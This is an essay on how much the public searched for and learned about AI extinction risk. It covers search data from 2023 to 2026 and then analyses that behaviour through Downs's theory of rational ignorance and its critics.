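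Google searches about existential risk from AI rose rapidly over these weeks. The events came close together while interest in AI generally was growing, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. The size of the peak is also unclear, because published charts of the episode put each topic on its own scale. They show when interest in extinction rose, but not whether it ever came close to interest in other topics, such as copyright.

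Some critics feared that talk of extinction would distract people from the harms AI was already causing. The search data offer little support for this. People searched more for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" after the spring than before it. In data from January 2022 onwards, greater interest in existential risk went with slightly fewer searches about copyright and slightly more for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most other topics showed no clear link. These comparisons can't rule out other causes for the changes in searches.

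The Atlantic's *It's a Weird Time to Be a Doomsday Prepper* (2023) reports that Ron Hubbard, whose Texas company builds bunkers, didn't think a single customer had mentioned AI. When war broke out in Ukraine, his phone had rung every 45 seconds for about two weeks. Another supplier had a list of 13 disasters he thought imminent, but he wasn't worried about AI because he expected one of the others to happen first. Bunker buyers are a small and unusual group, and a bunker may seem useless against a hostile superintelligence. Still, they spend heavily on surviving catastrophes, and in May 2023 AI wasn't one they had in mind.

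### The jump of summer 2025

Worldwide interest in "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on Google Trends on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August, and dropped back the next day to its earlier path of steady growth. This eight-week rise could easily be mistaken for public alarm.

No warning or accident explains the jump, and a European Commission consultation on its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which was suggested as a cause, probably doesn't either. The consultation could have led lawyers and compliance staff to search Google for reasons that had little to do with extinction. But it opened on 6 June, a day after the jump, and a consultation of about six weeks would have ended well before August. Interest prompted by news also tends to rise sharply and then fade, whereas this rise ended as abruptly as it began.

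A change in how Google collects or processes the data would fit that shape better. Something similar seems to have happened later. TickerTrends' *Correcting the Signal* describes a mid-October surge, apparently in the same year, that affected many unrelated terms at once in the same pattern. TickerTrends sells search data to investors and was advertising its own correction, so it had a reason to stress the fault. But shoppers and technology enthusiasts are unlikely to have changed their search habits on the same day.

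AI may also be generating some of the searches. Google's AI Mode breaks a person's question into several smaller searches and runs them all. Assertive Media, a marketing agency, suspects that such searches inflated Google Trends figures in 2025 and 2026. It points to searches for "seo", the marketing term for getting websites to rank well in search results, which rose steeply to a record after two decades of gradual change. Google says that it excludes AI Mode's searches from Trends, and Assertive Media has no direct evidence that they are included. Searches by other companies' AI agents are harder to exclude because some agents use a web browser much as a person would.

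No one has shown that either explanation accounts for the June jump. A simple check would be to look up unrelated terms, such as recipes or football clubs, for the same dates. If they also rose on 5 June and fell on 2 August, the jump came from how the data were produced. If only the AI terms did, somebody was searching for them, though perhaps not the public.

### September 2026

The rise in September 2026 had a much clearer trigger. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Gizmodo reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on major projects there, and moved to Anthropic only in 2026. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives".

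The next day, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had over 110 million views. By 10 September, Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million. These views measure exposure, since X shows people posts they haven't asked for. One person can also account for several views.

Coxon wasn't well known, and many others had given such warnings before him. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, had published one about six months earlier that also went viral, according to *Gândirea apocaliptică*, Antena 3's Romanian version of a *New York Times* essay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning spread when so many others had not. Preparation may have helped, since Coxon gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted. Axios stresses the response of Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science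 team. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. As a senior employee who was staying, he was harder to dismiss as disgruntled than Coxon, who was leaving.

More warnings followed within days. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of development and cooperation between countries. On 16 September *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job* (Charles, 2026) reported that Bilal Chughtai had left Google's AI company, warning that AI could kill everyone.

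People did turn to Google. Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reports changes in several searches, given here in English.

| Search | Reported rise on the month before | New level as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|
| "Will AI kill us all?" | More than 5,000% | More than 51 |
| "What do you need to survive" | 1,026% | About 11 |
| "Water purification tablets", "foraging guide", "how to make stone tools" | More than 500% | More than 6 |

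The article draws partly on an analysis by Nibble, which makes a learning app and benefits if people worry about gaps in their practical knowledge, but it attributes the 5,000% figure to Google Trends. That figure is probably not a measured value but the "Breakout" label, which Google Trends gives to rises above 5,000%, because the article gives an exact figure for a smaller rise and only a round minimum for this one. The true rise could be 60-fold or 600-fold.

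The article doesn't give the number of searches, the country or a comparison with a familiar term, so the size of the peak is unknown. Hardly anyone would have had a reason to search for those exact words before September, so even a small number of searches could produce a huge percentage increase. The month-to-month comparison also can't separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of Amodei's essay or the other resignations. A daily chart that included a familiar search, such as Taylor Swift or the weather, would answer most of these questions. Daily page views for Wikipedia's articles on AI risk would be better still because they are actual counts.

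Searches very likely rose, since a post with over 150 million views would be expected to send some people to Google, and the search phrase closely matches what Coxon and Hubinger had said. But a steep rise may not mean that a large number of people searched. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, used the Politico poll from the same weeks to describe the public mood, but a majority can tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity while only a small minority looks anything up.

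These figures are also not enough to tell how much higher the September peak was than the 2023 peak, because the 2023 charts covered a broad topic on its own scale and the 2026 report gives the growth of one phrase over one month.

### What people wanted to know

Someone who types "Will AI kill us all?" into a search engine has already heard the claim and wants to check it, or perhaps wants to hear that it's false. The search record doesn't show which of these the person wanted, or whether they read anything beyond the first result.

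Questions that readers sent to journalists are more revealing. *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a question-and-answer article from around the same time that Formosa Deportiva reposted, includes several. One reader asked how AI would actually kill them, whether through nuclear war, a virus or the breakdown of society, and complained that it all sounded too vague to take seriously. Another asked how these warnings differed from predictions of doom about earlier technologies. A third asked whether anyone could still control AI, and a fourth asked whether AI could keep its own power supply running once humans were gone.

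These readers were testing the argument rather than asking for reassurance, and their questions would take at least a paragraph to answer. Because they wrote to journalists, they were probably more engaged than the average person who searched that month.

The survival searches are weak evidence that people believed the warnings about AI and began to prepare. People can look up water purification tablets without thinking of AI, and a comparison with the previous month can't rule out a seasonal rise. Hannah Platts, a historian who works with Nibble, suggested that interest in old skills may reflect a wish for a simpler life during rapid technological change. Other events can also easily increase such searches. In the British figures from October, searches for "how to build a bunker" rose by more than 5,000% after official advice on floods, wildfires and power cuts.

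In the VIP-Grinders study, Americans searched for "will AI take over the world" almost five times as often as for "will AI take my job". This is puzzling because, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the backlash against AI centred until September 2026 on tangible problems, namely lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. The study has the faults described above, but the gap between the two searches is large enough to take somewhat seriously.

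Counting search phrases that mention AI will tend to understate curiosity about jobs. A person who fears for her job has more useful things to look up, such as training courses, vacancies or the prospects of her own profession, and none of these searches needs to mention AI. Someone who wonders about an AI takeover can hardly search for it without doing so. The counts therefore don't show that people care more about a takeover than about work.

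Neither Independent en Español nor The News International reports any searches about policy, such as laws, regulators or candidates. Some people may still have made such searches, since whoever compiled the published results chose which terms to check. The reader who asked whether AI could still be controlled mentioned governments, and the title of the question-and-answer article includes the question of what, if anything, "people like me" can do. Forlini complained that Coxon's post didn't answer that question. A person who doesn't know of any bill or proposal has no name to search for, so an interest in policy may appear only as a vague question about whether anyone is in charge.

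### Questions put to chatbots

By 2026 many people could ask a chatbot their questions, which Google Trends doesn't count. Chadha's *Saudi Arabia leads AI boom cooldown; India sees 83.5% search growth* describes a December 2026 report by Go Vista AI that compared Google searches with chatbot use. In India, Google searches related to AI grew by 83.5% in the year to September 2026, down from 175.4% the year before. Visits to the ChatGPT and Claude websites rose by 45.3% between September 2025 and September 2026.

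Searches were still growing quickly, so the report doesn't show that people had abandoned Google. Its data also included searches for the chatbots' own names, and people stop looking up a product once they know where to find it. But if some questions about AI have moved to chatbots, search data will understate curiosity more in 2026 than in 2023, so the rise between the two years will look smaller than it was.

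Visits to chatbot websites don't show how many people ask about AI risk, because people also visit for things like recipes and code. Only the companies that run the chatbots could count how many users asked in September whether AI would kill them. Chatbots are also a questionable source of independent answers, because they were trained by the companies whose plans had caused the alarm.

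## Why might a citizen rationally stay uninformed about so large a danger?

Before September 2026, few people searched for information about an AI catastrophe, although many told pollsters that one could happen. In 1957, the economist Anthony Downs published a theory that could explain this without assuming that people are lazy or foolish. He argued that citizens gain almost nothing by learning about politics, however much is at stake, because a single vote hardly ever decides who governs. He used the term "rational ignorance" for staying uninformed because the likely benefit of learning doesn't justify the effort.

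### Downs's argument

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, applied to politics the rule that an act is rational if its expected return is larger than its expected cost. By "rational" he meant only that people pursue their goals efficiently, so an emotional person can be rational too. The main cost of information is time. Even a free article takes time that the reader could spend on something else. The return is whatever the reader gains by making a better decision.

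A voter gains from learning only if it leads her to pick the better candidate when she would otherwise have picked the worse one, and only if her vote then decides the election. Learning is therefore worth its cost when

p × q × B > C

Here p is the probability that one person's vote decides the election, q is the probability that learning corrects her vote, B is the benefit to her of the better outcome, and C is the cost of learning. If learning raises her chance of picking the better candidate from 0.5 to 0.6, q is 0.1. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, the book that developed the article's argument, called B the "expected party differential", the difference between what a voter expects to gain from one party in office and from its rival. Hamilton, in *All the News That's Fit to Sell*, a book on the economics of journalism, also multiplies p, q and B and subtracts C.

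Downs accepted that p is not zero and can matter when an election looks very close. But he thought it was usually so small that even a trivial cost would outweigh the return, however much the voter stood to lose if the wrong party won. OpenStax's *Voter participation and costs of elections*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, quotes his conclusion that many citizens would be rational to invest nothing in political information.

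He made an exception for what people learn without trying, such as from news on the car radio or talk with colleagues. They would do these things anyway, so he didn't count the time as spent on becoming informed. His theory is therefore about why people look for information, not how they come across it. A driver can hear on the radio that an AI researcher has resigned in alarm and still have no reason, as a voter, to look into it.

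The theory covers every political subject, and Americans are poorly informed about many of them. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing during the 2004 presidential campaign, reported that almost 70% of Americans didn't know that Congress had recently added a prescription drug benefit to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. He also found that political knowledge had barely risen since the late 1930s, although people had become much better educated and information much easier to get. One would expect this if people gain almost nothing from learning about politics, since cutting the time needed from an hour to five minutes would then make no difference.

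### The return for a self-interested voter

Suppose a voter cares only about her own survival, and one presidential candidate's AI policy would lower her risk of death by one percentage point compared with the other's. When US government agencies judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value each death prevented at about $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks or accept in extra wages to take them. At that value, a one-percentage-point reduction in her risk is worth $100,000.

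For the chance of deciding the election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used forecasts made a week before the 2008 presidential election. They found that the average American voter had a chance of 1 in 60 million. If q is 0.1, the return on learning is

1/60,000,000 × 0.1 × $100,000 ≈ $0.00017

This is about a sixtieth of a cent, which would pay for about a fortieth of a second of reading if the voter values her time at $25 an hour.

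Now suppose AI is certain to kill her if the wrong candidate wins and certain not to if the right one does. B rises to $10 million, but the return is only 1.7 cents, which is worth about two and a half seconds of her time. Typing a question into Google and glancing at the first result takes perhaps ten seconds, which costs her 7 cents.

The $10 million figure isn't meant for certain death, since most people would give up everything they owned to avoid it. But using a much higher value hardly changes the result. At $1 billion, the return is $1.67, or about four minutes of her time. To justify a single hour of reading, she would have to value the outcome at $15 billion.

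For a self-interested voter, then, the size of the danger barely matters. This makes the theory unusually relevant to existential risk, because most people would expect a greater danger to attract more study. Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 may have made some people think the stakes were a hundred times higher, but under this theory that alone would not have justified even a ten-second search. The people who searched must have had some reason other than voting better in their own interest.

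The return on learning is much higher if everyone learns. Suppose every voter spent an hour reading about AI, and this raised the better candidate's chance of winning by ten percentage points. Each voter would give up $25 of time and gain $10,000 in expected safety. But a voter who skipped the reading would gain the same $10,000 as long as the others did it, and if nobody else read, her hour of reading would achieve almost nothing.

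Downs called such benefits indivisible, because everyone receives them whether or not they helped to produce them. He wrote that every voter therefore shirks his share of the work of becoming informed, and the election fails to reflect what people would want if they knew more (page reproduced in Cafe Hayek, 2017). Governments usually solve this kind of problem by compulsion, such as taxing people to pay for national defence. Downs thought this wouldn't work for information, because being well informed is hard to measure and people don't agree on how much a citizen should know. He wrote that democracies had done no more than make children take courses in subjects such as civics and history.

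The argument assumes that each voter takes everyone else's behaviour as given. A reader who commented on Gelman's *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) rejected that assumption. He compared voters to the two prisoners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who both end up worse off if each pursues only his own interest. He argued that cooperating is rational because everyone does worse if all rational people stay home instead of voting. By that reasoning, the return that should guide a voter's decision to read about AI is closer to $10,000 than to a sixtieth of a cent. But her decision doesn't cause millions of strangers to read too, so the larger figure is a better argument for a public information campaign than for spending an hour of her own time reading.

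### Voters who care about other people

A rational voter doesn't have to be selfish. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argued in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) that voting can be worthwhile for people who want to improve the lives of others. The same reasoning can apply to learning enough to decide how to vote.

Suppose that the candidate's policy lowers the risk of death by one percentage point for all 330 million Americans, and that the voter gives each stranger's safety 1% of the weight she gives her own. The benefit to each stranger is then worth $1,000 to her, and the benefit to all of them $330 billion. With the same p and q as before, the return on learning is

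1/60,000,000 × 0.1 × $330,000,000,000 = $550

At $25 an hour, this would pay for 22 hours of reading. Her own safety still adds only a sixtieth of a cent.

The return is so much higher because the size of the population works in two directions. In a country ten times as large, with elections just as close, her vote would be about a tenth as likely to decide the result, but it would affect ten times as many people. In symbols, p is roughly k/N, where N is the population and k depends on how close the election is likely to be. If b is the benefit to each person and w the weight she gives to a stranger, the return is

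(k/N) × q × (N × w × b) = k × q × w × b

N cancels out. In this example k is 330/60, or 5.5, so the return is 5.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 × $100,000, or $550 again. A selfish voter counts only one person's benefit, so nothing offsets the small p. Gelman's 2024 post quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that voting does more good than it costs roughly when electing the preferred candidate would benefit the average citizen by more than voting costs the voter.

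### How small is the chance of deciding an election?

The population cancels out only if p, the chance that one vote is decisive, shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of voters, and some writers think it shrinks far faster. The philosopher Jason Brennan's post *On the probability of being decisive* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2012) contrasts Gelman's estimates from polling data with formulas that start from abstract assumptions. Brennan accepted that Gelman might be right but complained that Gelman had not explained where the formulas go wrong.

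The usual formula for the chance of a tied election treats every voter as an independent toss of a slightly biased coin. If 100 million people vote and each has a 50.1% chance of choosing the same candidate, the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 10⁹¹. With a chance that small, concern for others could never make reading worthwhile. But if each voter's chance is exactly 50%, the same formula puts a tie at about 1 in 12,500. The answer depends almost entirely on the exact bias, which no forecaster knows to within a tenth of a percentage point.

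Once the formula allows for this uncertainty, it no longer gives such tiny probabilities. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a candidate will get between 48% and 52% of 100 million votes, with every result in that range equally likely. The range contains 4 million possible vote totals and one of them is a tie, so the chance of a tie is 1 in 4 million.

Ord found a minimum for p that can be calculated from very little data. He assumes that one result is the most likely and that results become steadily less likely on either side of it. The underdog wins at about half of the n possible vote totals, and on this assumption a tie is at least as likely as any one of those totals. If the underdog's chance of winning is u, the chance of a tie is therefore at least u ÷ (n/2), or 2u/n. For an underdog with a 20% chance of winning and 100 million voters, that is 1 in 250 million.

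This minimum is of little use when the result is a foregone conclusion, because u is then close to zero. Gelman notes that a tie in California is much less likely than 1 in 20 million, even though no more than 20 million people vote there. Ord's proof also covers only elections in which the candidate with the most votes wins. It doesn't cover US presidential elections, in which most states give all their electoral votes to whoever wins the state. Gelman and colleagues therefore multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be needed for victory by the chance that the state would be tied if it was needed.

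One vote can affect the outcome even in an election close enough for recounts and lawsuits, although some critics say that those would settle it instead. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, for example, the first count put one candidate ahead by 215 votes out of about 2.8 million, and the recount put his opponent ahead by 225. But as Gelman (2016) replied to a reader, one vote can also trigger the recount or lawsuit. Within the range of disputed margins, each extra vote slightly changes a candidate's chance of winning, and those small changes add up to about the same p. Gelman also thought that a 1 in 1,000 chance of hacking or fraud would reduce p by perhaps a tenth at most.

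Where a voter lives matters much more. Gelman estimated in his post that a voter in New Hampshire or Colorado had about a 1 in a million chance of deciding the 2016 presidential election. In uncompetitive states, the chance was around 1 in a billion or lower, though he called those figures speculative. The table shows what these chances imply for the AI example, with q at 0.1 throughout.

| Voter | Chance of deciding the election | Return if only her own risk counts (one point lower) | Return if only her own certain death is at stake | Return if she gives 330 million others a 1% weight (one point lower) |
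|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire or Colorado, 2016 | 1 in 1 million | 1 cent | $1 | $33,000 |
| The four states where a vote mattered most, 2008 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 cents | 10 cents | $3,300 |
| Average US voter, 2008 | 1 in 60 million | 0.017 cents | 1.7 cents | $550 |
| Uncompetitive state, 2016 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 cents | 0.1 cents | $33 |

A selfish voter facing certain death could justify only a couple of minutes of reading, even in the closest states, but a voter who cares about others could justify more than an hour even in an uncompetitive state, and weeks of study in New Hampshire.

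### What the $550 depends on

The weight on strangers is the least certain number in the calculation. A weight of 1% means that the voter cares as much about saving a hundred strangers as about saving herself. If she gives each stranger a weight of one in 100,000, the return falls to 55 cents.

The calculation also assumes that her concern grows in proportion to the number of people at risk. Many people would feel much the same about a threat to 10,000 strangers as about a threat to 330 million. If her concern stopped growing at 10,000, the return would be 1.7 cents, no more than a selfish voter gets when her own life is at stake. But human extinction would also kill everyone outside the United States. If the policy protected all 8 billion people equally and she gave each a 1% weight, the return would be about $13,000.

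A one-point reduction in everyone's risk is also a lot to expect from an election. Congress might block the president's policy, companies might evade it, or a developer in another country might cause the catastrophe. If the better candidate would lower the risk by only a hundredth of a point, the return is $5.50. If neither candidate has said anything about AI, the voter may be unable to tell which is better, and reading about the danger won't improve her vote.

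Because the factors multiply, modest doubts about several of them can greatly reduce the return. If p, q, w and b were each a tenth of the figures used here, the return would be five and a half cents. So concern for others can make it rational to learn about AI, but this doesn't show that most people who care about others and stay uninformed are making a mistake.

There is also good reason to count that concern. In his 2016 post, Gelman argued that people of all ideologies generally vote for what they think is best for the country. A person can vote for lower taxes, for instance, because she thinks they will help the economy and not because she wants to pay less herself. But he doesn't claim that this kind of calculation is why people vote, and critics of Downs doubt that people make one when they decide what to learn.

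### The cost of judging claims about AI

Reading about AI is easy, but working out whom to believe takes effort. Somin cites a classic list of what a voter needs, at minimum, to influence policy on an issue. The voter must know that the issue exists, have a position on it and know where the candidates stand. Somin adds that she needs some idea of which policies would achieve what she wants. For frontier AI, that means judging whether the danger is real, whether a proposal such as outside testing would reduce it, and whether a candidate would carry the proposal out.

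Experts disagree on the first of these. Some, like Evan Hubinger, take the risk of extinction within a decade seriously, while other researchers dismiss such predictions as speculation. People who have worked on AI for years know the same facts and still disagree, so a voter is unlikely to settle the matter in 22 hours. In the formula, this difficulty makes q smaller and C larger. If the reading raised her chance of picking the better candidate by only two percentage points instead of ten, the return would fall from $550 to $110, the value of less than four and a half hours of her time.

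An hour or two of reading may still be worth a voter's time. Downs's rule applies to each additional piece of information, and she usually learns the most from the first few. In the first hour she might learn what the warnings are about, who is making them and what the candidates have said. By the twentieth hour she might be reading technical arguments that she can't evaluate. Expert disagreement is a better reason to stop early than to read nothing at all.

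On most issues, voters save time by relying on parties. Downs argued that it is rational to compare the parties' general ideologies rather than each policy, as long as ideology is a reasonable guide to what each party does. A voter who wants stricter gun laws hardly needs to read anything to know which US party to support. This shortcut has been less useful for AI. The issue was not yet polarised in 2025, so a voter who wanted stricter AI rules could not safely assume that either party shared her view.

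A citizen also has to allow for the motives of the people who inform her. Downs pointed out that persuaders can mislead without saying anything false, by leaving out facts that don't help them. AI companies know the most about their own systems but have a lot to gain or lose from regulation, while campaigners have a reason to choose the most alarming cases. Comparing the two sides' claims takes her more time than reading either side alone.

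### Acting without a vote

Citizens can also try to reduce the danger by writing to a member of Congress, giving money to a campaign or joining a protest. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to act even when every member would benefit. Each member gets the benefit whether or not he contributes, and his own contribution is too small to matter much, so he leaves the work to others. Protection from human extinction is an extreme case of this free-rider problem, because no one can be excluded from the protection.

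Suppose that a $10 million campaign for AI regulation would lower everyone's risk of death by a thousandth of a percentage point, and that each dollar contributes equally. A $100 donation would then produce $330,000 worth of safety across the United States, but only a tenth of a cent's worth for the donor. If she cared only about herself, she would lose almost the whole $100. If she valued each stranger's safety at 1% of her own, the donation would be worth about $3,300 to her. Concern for others can therefore make donating worthwhile, as it can with voting, but she would have to know which campaigns work, and finding out takes time and effort.

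Olson thought that large groups overcome the free-rider problem mainly through compulsion or rewards that only contributors receive. A professional association, for example, can offer its members insurance or a journal. An organisation that campaigns against existential risk can offer supporters companionship and a sense of purpose, but it can't keep the extra safety from people who gave nothing.

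Small groups have more reason to stay informed, because each member has more at stake. Suppose a proposed rule would cost an AI company $1 billion. Lobbying that cut the chance of the rule by one percentage point would be worth up to $10 million to the company, enough to pay for people who study every clause. The public might lose far more from weaker rules, but the loss would be spread over hundreds of millions of people who each have little reason to read the bill. A reader of Gelman's 2016 post drew the same contrast, arguing that a 1 in a million chance of deciding an election was not enough to make people stay informed, while special interests get a good return on their time.

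Downs gave four reasons why a rational person might become well informed: enjoying the subject, expecting a very close election, lobbying, and persuading other voters. But a purely self-interested person would have to persuade a great many voters for the effort to be worthwhile. Even if she could sway 10,000 votes, she would have only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of deciding the presidential election, so persuasion would be worth $1.67 to her in the original AI example. People who organise campaigns to persuade voters must be motivated by a salary, enjoyment or concern for others.

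### Information people can use themselves

Under this theory, people may still look for information about AI for reasons other than voting. Hamilton, following Downs, distinguishes information that people want as consumers, as workers, for entertainment and as voters. A worker who doesn't find out which skills employers want loses the benefit of knowing, but a voter who stays uninformed still gets whatever government the others choose. Hamilton thinks the market supplies the first three kinds relatively well because the people who benefit from them look for them.

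Suppose a student is choosing between two training courses, and AI will take over much of the work in one of the fields, so that the wrong choice would cost her $50,000 over her career. If some reading raises her chance of choosing correctly by five percentage points, it is worth $2,500 to her. Unlike a voter, she doesn't have to discount this value by the small chance that her choice will be decisive, because she alone decides which course she takes. The reading is worth about 15 million times as much to her as learning about AI risk is to the self-interested voter.

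We should therefore expect people to look for information about how AI affects their careers, savings and children's schooling, even if they never look up how it is regulated. The search data can neither confirm nor rule this out, because such searches often don't mention AI.

People can do little in their private lives with information about extinction, and even a fairly high risk would change most personal decisions only slightly. Someone who believed there was a 10% chance of extinction within the next decade could reasonably save a little less for retirement. That risk would lower the expected value of a pension 30 years away by about as much as earning a third of a percentage point less in interest each year. Most savers don't track their returns that closely. Someone who put the risk at 80% would have reason to change much more, such as when to retire or whether to train for a career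 that takes ten years to enter.

People also have more reason to learn about a danger if they can move away from it. Somin argues that "foot voting", or moving to a place with better policies, encourages people to inform themselves because each person decides alone whether to move. Someone who dislikes data centres can check local building plans before buying a house. But nobody can escape human extinction by moving, so people have to rely on collective action to avoid it.

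Some people will read about extinction anyway, because they find it interesting or feel that they should. Hamilton told Gerber in *The best books on The Economics of News* that most people leave subjects such as global warming policy for others to read about, but that duty, diversion and drama still create a market for news about public affairs. Coxon's resignation was dramatic, and a reader interested in the story itself has a reason to follow it even if her vote doesn't matter. She may stop reading, though, when the coverage turns to testing standards.

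Others learn about the danger while looking for information they can use. A programmer who reads about each new model to keep up at work will probably come across reports of how it behaved in safety tests, with almost no extra effort. This may be one reason heavy users of AI report hearing so much more about it than people who don't use it.

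## Is public ignorance of AI risk really a rational choice?

On Downs's account, a citizen who reads nothing about AI has in some sense chosen not to, because the effort would outweigh what she could expect to gain. Critics doubt that most people make this choice. People may not know that there is something to learn, may prefer comfortable beliefs, or may leave the subject to others they trust. Each of these would also have kept searches low before 2026, so the low level alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

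### Not knowing what there is to know

People can weigh the value of information only if they know that it exists. Evans and Friedman (2011), in *“Search” Vs. “Browse”*, argue that economists overlook this. Economists usually describe a person who looks for something specific, such as the cheapest flight, and can guess what finding it would be worth. But someone who has never heard that developers test AI models for signs of deception can't have decided that the results aren't worth reading. Evans and Friedman call this kind of ignorance "radical", and Friedman has also called it "inadvertent".

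In *Rational Ignorance Can't Explain Voter Behavior* (Cato Unbound, 2013), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman extends the idea to people who know that a subject exists but think they already understand it. Someone who is sure that AI doom is science fiction, or sure that it's coming, sees no reason to read further, even though she may be missing a fact that would change her mind.

Friedman thinks the evidence refutes Downs. He cites surveys in which 70% of voters called their own vote "really important" and 89% said influencing government policy was an important reason for voting. Knowing that their votes hardly count can't be why people who believe this stay uninformed. He also points out that voters don't choose candidates at random, so they must think they know enough to choose well.

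Somin replied in Cato Unbound's *Why (Most) Political Ignorance is Rational and Why it Matters* (2013) that people settle for less information when less depends on the decision. He was willing to call *The Hunger Games* probably the best film of 2012 without having seen most of its competitors, but he would have looked into the question if he alone had chosen the Oscar winner. This answers the point about random voting. The survey figures are harder to dismiss, although a voter may call her vote important because she thinks voting is a duty, not because she expects to decide the result.

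Somin also doubts that inadvertent ignorance can explain why people don't know basic facts. In 2010, two-thirds of Americans didn't know that the economy had grown over the previous year. Most of the public called the economy the most important issue in the election, so they would have known that growth was relevant.

The same objection applies to AI. In December 2025, 24% of the Existential Risk Observatory's participants named AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of extinction, while few people were searching for information about it. These participants may not have known what safety tests or bills existed, but they knew there was a danger to read about. Some people also think they don't know enough, and many gave that answer when Quinnipiac University asked about AI's leaders.

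### Can ignorance be both rational and radical?

Gibbons argues in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical* that Downs's supporters and critics can both be right. In his view, a person is rationally ignorant if she knows that she could learn about politics but prefers to do something else, perhaps because politics makes her anxious. She doesn't need to have thought about her chance of deciding an election. Someone who overhears colleagues discussing a candidate's economic plan and doesn't follow it up is rationally ignorant. The same person may be radically ignorant of academic debates she has never heard of.

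This part of the reply succeeds. By 2026 many people had heard that AI might be dangerous, so those who read no further at least had the chance to choose. Far fewer can have known about particular safety tests. But the reply also makes the theory less useful, because if preferring to do something else is enough to make ignorance rational, the theory no longer predicts who will learn about a subject, or when. Downs's version does predict this, because it ties learning to the chance of casting a decisive vote.

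Gibbons goes further, claiming that the same ignorance can be both rational and radical. He cites psychological research on how people respond to incentives without being aware of it. A person could therefore stay ignorant because she has little incentive to learn, without ever noticing that she is doing so. This might happen through habit. A driver who ignores a recall notice may break down and read the next one more carefully, but a voter who ignores a bill never finds out the consequences of her ignorance, so she may gradually stop noticing political news.

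The claim that public ignorance of AI risk is a rational choice is plausible but not established. Ignorance is a response to incentives only if changing the incentives would change it, and only an experiment or something close to one can show that.

### Beliefs that cost nothing

The economist Bryan Caplan went further than Downs in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He argued that a voter has no reason to learn and also no reason to give up a false belief that she enjoys, which he called rational irrationality. Suppose that a false belief about AI makes her vote for a candidate whose policy would raise her own risk of death by one percentage point. With the figures used earlier, the expected cost to her is

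1/60,000,000 × $100,000 ≈ $0.0017

If the belief gives her comfort worth more than a sixth of a cent, she is better off keeping it. A false belief about her car's brakes would harm her far more, so she has good reason to check whether that belief is true.

In *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance*, Bennett and Friedman (2008) object that Caplan assumes without evidence that voters make their mistakes knowingly. Somin's defence of the theory doesn't need that assumption. He compares political partisans to sports fans, who sincerely believe that the referee was wrong but make little effort to check.

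Antonin Scalia, a conservative Supreme Court justice, said he had stopped reading the liberal *Washington Post* because it upset him. Somin treats this as avoiding unpleasant information, while Friedman thinks Scalia believed the newspaper was wrong. He would have cancelled his subscription either way, so knowing what people read does little to show which of the two theories is right.

Caplan's argument extends easily to AI. A citizen's opinion hardly affects the danger, so she can believe whatever makes her feel better or impresses her friends. A shareholder in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, has a small financial reason to think the danger is exaggerated. An employee of an AI company has a larger one, since her salary depends on the work, which might continue even if she left. Only a few executives and senior officials have enough influence for their own false beliefs to do them much harm.

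This argument has no data behind it, and parts of its reasoning are weak. The shareholder can accept the danger and still keep her shares, because selling them would barely reduce it. The employee's case depends on how little she cares about other people. If her work raises the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point, the added danger to herself is equivalent to a loss of only $100, at $10 million per life. But across 8 billion people, the same increase in risk amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. If she gave each stranger only a millionth of the weight she gives herself, she would still value preventing those deaths at $800,000. Ignoring them is in her interest only if she cares about almost nobody else, or if a replacement would do the same damage.

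It is also unclear which beliefs about AI are comfortable. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, which is not a comforting belief. A supporter of Caplan could answer that people also get satisfaction from alarm, for example by expressing anger at technology companies. But then the theory would fit a frightened public as well as a complacent one. Testing it would require a prediction made in advance, such as that people who buy shares in AI companies will then lower their estimates of the danger.

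### Relying on people who know more

Voters may need very little knowledge if they can follow someone who has it. Samuel Popkin argued in *The Reasoning Voter* (1991) that people make reasonable choices from small pieces of information that political scientists call cues, such as a party label or an endorsement.

The political scientist Arthur Lupia published a test of the idea in 1994. In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing insurance ballot measures, with insurers, trial lawyers and consumer campaigners backing different ones. Lupia surveyed voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. Those who knew few details of the measures but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed voters. Those who knew neither voted differently. Lupia didn't control who knew what, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the results suggest that one easily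 learned fact can replace a lot of study.

The insurers' position was a useful cue because their interests were clear. A driver who wanted cheaper insurance could oppose whatever the insurers supported. People can therefore learn from a source they distrust, as long as they know which way it is biased.

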